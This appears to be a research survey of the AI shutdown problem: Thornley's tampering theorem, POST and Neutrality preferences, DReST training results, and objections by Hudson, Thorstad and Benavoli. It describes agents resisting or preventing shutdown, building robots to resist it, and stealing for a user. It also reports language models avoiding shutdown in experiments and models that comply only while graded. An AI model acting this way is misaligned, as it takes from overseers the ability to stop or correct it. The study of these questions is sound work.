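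The test didn't involve shutdown requests, but the same motive would be hard to detect in a model trained with Hudson's reward. Every acceptance earns δ during training, so a model that wants the grader's approval accepts as reliably as one that holds the transformed goal. The two could behave differently once the model believes that nobody is grading it, and by then it can refuse. Removing that ability after training isn't a simple fix, because an agent that does hold the transformed goal, and knows that it can no longer refuse, values the direct route at 5 and the detour at 9, so it takes the detour and pushes the button.

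## Preferences that do not compare lifetimes of different length

An agent that blocks its off switch prefers continuing to run over being shut down. The methods described so far still let the agent compare these outcomes, but change the rewards or information it uses. Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that don't compare them at all.

### How ordinary preferences lead to tampering

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, the probability of a press is g. It can lower this to f or raise it to h. Let P be the prospect it faces after a press and U the prospect it faces otherwise. Its three options are then

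prevent: fP + (1 − f)U,

leave: gP + (1 − g)U,

press: hP + (1 − h)U, with f < g < h.

Thorstad lists the six conditions of the main theorem:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. A higher chance of something it prefers is better.
4. Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference.
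5. It plans by working backwards from what it would choose at the next step.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers U to P reliably prevents the press, and one that prefers P to U reliably causes it. The agent knows which prospects follow each action (Condition 5) and can treat U and P as the same prospects whichever action it takes (Conditions 4 and 6). It then ranks the three actions by the probability of a press (Condition 3) and chooses according to that ranking (Conditions 1 and 2). For example, if the press probabilities f, g and h are 10%, 50% and 90%, and U is worth 10 and P is worth 0, the actions have expected values of 9, 5 and 1.

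An agent with no preference between U and P would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Thornley also proves, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one or the other. If an agent can rank every pair of prospects, it lacks a preference only when the two are exactly equal in value, as utility indifference also required, and one extra paperclip on either side then creates a preference.

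### A lack of preference that a bonus doesn't settle

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. A trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The proposal, called POST for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", has two parts:

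- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of different lengths.

There are two ways to lack a preference. An indifferent agent starts to prefer one option as soon as that option improves, however slightly. An agent with a preferential gap goes on choosing either one after at least some improvements. Write (5) for making five paperclips and then being off, and (4, 3) for making four, then three, and then being off:

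| Choice | Agent indifferent between (5) and (4, 3) | POST agent |
|---|---|---|
| (5) or (4, 3) | Either | Either |
| (6) or (5) | Always (6) | Always (6) |
| (6) or (4, 3) | Always (6) | Either |

The POST agent's preferences are therefore incomplete: it wants more paperclips, but no number of them makes it favour one length over another.

### From certain outcomes to uncertain ones

A real agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give a positive probability to the same set of lengths, even if those probabilities differ greatly. For example, resisting shutdown might lower the probability of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but the two lotteries are same-length because early and late shutdown remain possible in both. He argues that a competent agent always chooses between same-length lotteries,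 because an agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never change its mind in response to evidence and would bet everything against that length for no gain.

Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between them, provided that it prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

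Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to handle. Thornley assumes that if an agent has any preference between such lotteries, it must also prefer one plan to another whenever the first is better with high enough probability and never worse. The table gives the dollars earned by six plans in three equally likely situations, with "s" for a short trajectory and "l" for a long one.

| Plan | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
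|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3s | 3s | 3s |
| B | 2s | 2s | 5l |
| C | 1s | 4l | 4l |
| D | 3l | 3l | 3l |
| E | 5s | 2l | 2l |
| F | 4s | 4s | 1l |

Plan A is better than B in the first two situations, and the agent has no preference in the third because the lengths differ. If a probability of two thirds is high enough, the agent must prefer A to B. By the same reasoning it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, so its preferences run in a circle. Larger tables produce the same kind of circle for any threshold below certainty. An agent whose preferences never run in a circle therefore has no preference between lotteries that share only some lengths.

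The assumption about high probabilities is the weakest part of this argument. An agent could prefer A to B and have no preference between C and D, which would break the circle. Thornley would call such an agent arbitrary, but it could still be competent. He adds that designers can train for the rule about lotteries directly, without needing the derivation.

### Why the agent won't pay to stay on

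The next condition is that an agent that lacks a preference between several prospects won't pay to shift probability between them. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which free flavour you get, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If you have no preference among the flavours, you would refuse, because you don't care about the change.

From this Thornley derives a rule he calls Neutrality. Let X and Y be same-length lotteries, and let Xₗ and Yₗ be what they offer if the trajectory turns out to have length l. If the agent finds Xₗ at least as good as Yₗ for every possible length, and better for at least one, it reliably chooses X. The proof has three steps:

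1. Split each lottery into its parts, X₁, X₂ and so on, one for each length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between parts of different length, so it doesn't care how likely each length is.
3. Choosing Y would therefore mean accepting a worse part for some length in return for a shift in probability that the agent doesn't care about. By the ice cream condition, it chooses X.

In Thornley's main example, an agent that wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

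| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, and would sacrifice up to 1.6 paperclips to do so. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. It allows shutdown because that is better by one paperclip in both columns, and it would still do so if the difference were only a thousandth of a paperclip.

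Thornley concludes that a neutral agent never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every lifetime length and better at some length. He also assumes that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one. He expects the condition to hold in almost every situation, since resisting uses time and energy that the agent could put toward its goal. By the same reasoning, the agent doesn't use resources to bring about its own shutdown.

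The condition fails if the agent blocks shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button because that is the best site. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down. He also expects copies of the agent to be neutral, because a perfect copy is easy to make, while a capable agent that isn't neutral would require new training.

A more worrying exception arises when survival is evidence that the agent is powerful. In a modified example, an agent that resists and survives therefore makes ten paperclips in the second step instead of two. Resisting gives 0 paperclips in the shorter lifetime and 10 in the longer one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. Neither option is better at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the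 agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

### Making the agent useful

Neutrality also doesn't settle whether an agent should invest. Earning a dollar now beats earning three dollars in the next step if shutdown comes first, and loses to it otherwise. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, by which the agent maximises

Σ uₗ(Xₗ),

the sum over all possible lengths of the expected utility given that length. The probability of each length doesn't appear. In the investment example, taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

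The designer sets the relative scale of the utilities by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gains at one length and certain gains at another. Suppose a dollar counts equally at both lengths. The proof then compares investing, (0, 3), with taking the dollar, (1, 1), as follows:

1. The agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.8) by Neutrality.
2. It is indifferent between (0, 2.8) and (1.4, 1.4), because moving a gain from one length to the other makes no difference.
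3. It prefers (1.4, 1.4) to (1, 1) by Neutrality, and so by transitivity it prefers investing.

An agent that follows this rule behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. It can have accurate beliefs about its influence, but they don't change its choices. The designer can make it act on any fixed set of probabilities for the different lifetime lengths by changing the scales. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if nobody will ever shut them down.

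The same indifference makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 in the next step if it is still running. It has a 99% chance of being shut down if it steals and a 1% chance if it works. Working has an expected total of $100 and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more for any given lifetime length. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and train it to dislike theft, which helps if the first theft does little damage.

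The stronger rule also settles cases that Neutrality leaves open, but some of its answers are unwelcome. In the example where survival is evidence of power, resisting totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4, so the agent resists.

The coin trick from utility indifference can also be tried here. Suppose an agent earns 1 in each of two steps and then tosses a coin. After heads, it will run for a third step and earn nothing. After tails, it would earn 3 in the third step, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown after tails. A larger share of long trajectories would then include the 3, which raises their average total from 2.5 to 3.33. With equal scales, the agent builds the robot if the cost is below about 0.42. Thornley answers that the agent has to bind itself in advance, since after the toss it would no longer pay to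 resist, and that the cheapest way to bind itself would probably be easy for people to notice.

### Training agents to vary their length

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward called DReST, which pays less for lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent repeats the same task several times without being able to tell the runs apart. In run i its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × score / (best possible score for the chosen length),

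where n counts earlier runs of that length, k is the number of available lengths and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were both short. In the third run the best short trajectory earns 0.9 and the best long one earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing the length at random and then doing as well as it can at that length.

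Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that simple agents learned this behaviour in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks and language models. They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the best possible score for the chosen length that the agent achieves. In unfamiliar grids, networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 under an ordinary reward. Both scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 under the ordinary reward.

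For language models, the first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported almost perfect neutrality. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their results, and they reran the tests with larger models, options in random order and reasoning before each answer. In the October 2026 update, four models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality and at least 0.99 for usefulness. Ordinary fine-tuning left neutrality at 0.06 or less.

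These questions offered a choice between fixed lengths. To test Neutrality itself, the researchers let the models pay to change the odds. In one prompt, a model is writing a summary of a legal case and can spend time on a script that keeps it running:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 3 (65%) | 9 (35%) | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 (25%) | 7 (75%) | 5.5 |

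Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST made models 5 to 20 percentage points less likely to give something up to influence shutdown, and 17 to 27 points less likely in a follow-up where influencing shutdown brought little benefit. The models had seen no lotteries in training, so this is some evidence that the behaviour generalises as the theory predicts. But Neutrality requires that models never do this, and these models were only answering questions about shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, offers a more realistic test by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded run of an agent and letting the agent verify the request's signature before deciding whether to stop.

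### Small chances of survival

Because Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length is, it is open to Hudson's objection that the agent plans around tiny chances of surviving a shutdown order. Suppose people announce that they will shut the agent down after its current step, and there is a one in a million chance that the shutdown fails. The agent can finish a report worth 1, or leave it unfinished and prepare work that would be worth 100 in the next step. With equal scales, Neutrality+ assigns 2 to finishing the report (1 for each length) and 100 to preparing the work, so the agent leaves the report unfinished even though the shutdown will almost certainly succeed.

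Changing the scales helps only partly. If early shutdown counts 50 times as much as survival, the totals are 51 and 100, and the agent still abandons the report. A higher ratio would fix this case but make the agent too short-sighted in ordinary ones, because the scales don't adjust when the announcement arrives. A designer could instead train the agent to place little value on anything it produces after an announced shutdown, which POST permits. This would give the agent a reason to avoid announcements, but a weak one, since long trajectories rarely contain an announced shutdown that failed. The objection mainly concerns wasted effort, because the agent still won't give anything up to make the shutdown fail.

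### When people want an agent to shut down

Thorstad questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. He first argues that the existential risk case depends on whether an agent stops on request when its actions would lead to catastrophe, while the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He compares the theorem's agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

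A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose an agent expects 10 from carrying on, and a request convinces it that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Its expectation falls to 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, so it prefers to be off. The theorem still applies, but now implies that the agent will press the button, which Thorstad doesn't count as a failure. Second, an agent may care about obeying requests for their own sake, in which case it violates condition 6.

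Both replies assume an agent that cares about people to some extent. Thornley argues that it is hard to train an agent to always do what we want, or to be reliably averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the agent's values and on its believing the warning, as in the off-switch game. POST is meant for cases where the agent lacks those values or doesn't believe the warning.

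Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. He discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving mathematics problems. None of the tasks involved serious harm. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of the three models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

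His other complaint is about performance. In one of his grids, an agent that presses a button to delay shutdown has time to collect two coins instead of one. A DReST agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same if the delay were worth a thousand coins. He compares its reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

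Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You should pay, because you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one. The POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so by its own preferences it makes no mistake. Thornley also expects the random choices to disappear in real use, where every option leaves every length possible. But Thorstad is right that the user may lose a great deal. A deployed agent would refuse to give up one coin to raise its chance of earning another hundred from 1% to 99%. It would be as unwilling to give up coins for permission to run longer as for a way to block the switch. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

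### Infinitely large priorities

Benavoli and colleagues, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the comparison between shutdown and the task but give shutdown instructions absolute priority. In their shutdown game, the robot learns what a human wants from her choices, and each act combines a way of doing the task with a response to her shutdown instruction. They recover Thornley's results by assuming that her preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and vice versa. Utility is then a sum of two parts,

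u(task) + v(on or off).

Suppose the task is worth 10 if the robot runs and 0 if it doesn't, and let k be the extra value of being off. No value of k makes the robot follow both an instruction to stop and an instruction to continue. If k is 5, it keeps running even when the human tells it to stop, and if k is 12, it switches itself off even when she tells it to continue.

The value of being off therefore has to depend on what the human says. For the agent to comply, shutting down must be better than evading shutdown when she says "shut down", and staying on must be better than shutting down when she says "don't shut down". Benavoli and colleagues note that this idea is simple but hard to learn from data about people's choices.

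A finite reward for compliance, like Nayebi's finite weights, is enough only if the value of the task has a limit. Without one, compliance has to be worth infinitely more than the task, which violates the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. Benavoli and colleagues represent such preferences by a list of utilities in lexicographic order:

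(compliance, task).

The robot scores each act with two numbers, the first for compliance and the second for task performance, and compares the second only if the first are equal. An act that complies with shutdown and scores (1, 0) therefore beats one that evades it and scores (0, 1,000,000). The robot remains useful because, among acts that comply equally well, it picks the best for the task. The same structure has also been suggested for language models, with a developer's system-level instructions ranking strictly above a user's requests.

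This works well when the robot knows whether each act complies. If it is uncertain and compares expected values entry by entry, any difference in the probability of compliance outweighs the whole task. If checking its receiver again would reduce the chance of missing a shutdown order from one in a billion to one in two billion, the robot would check before starting any work, and would keep checking as long as each check helped at all. The designer can avoid this by having the robot treat very small differences as ties, but must then decide how much risk of disobedience the task can justify, which is the trade-off that the infinite priority was meant to remove.
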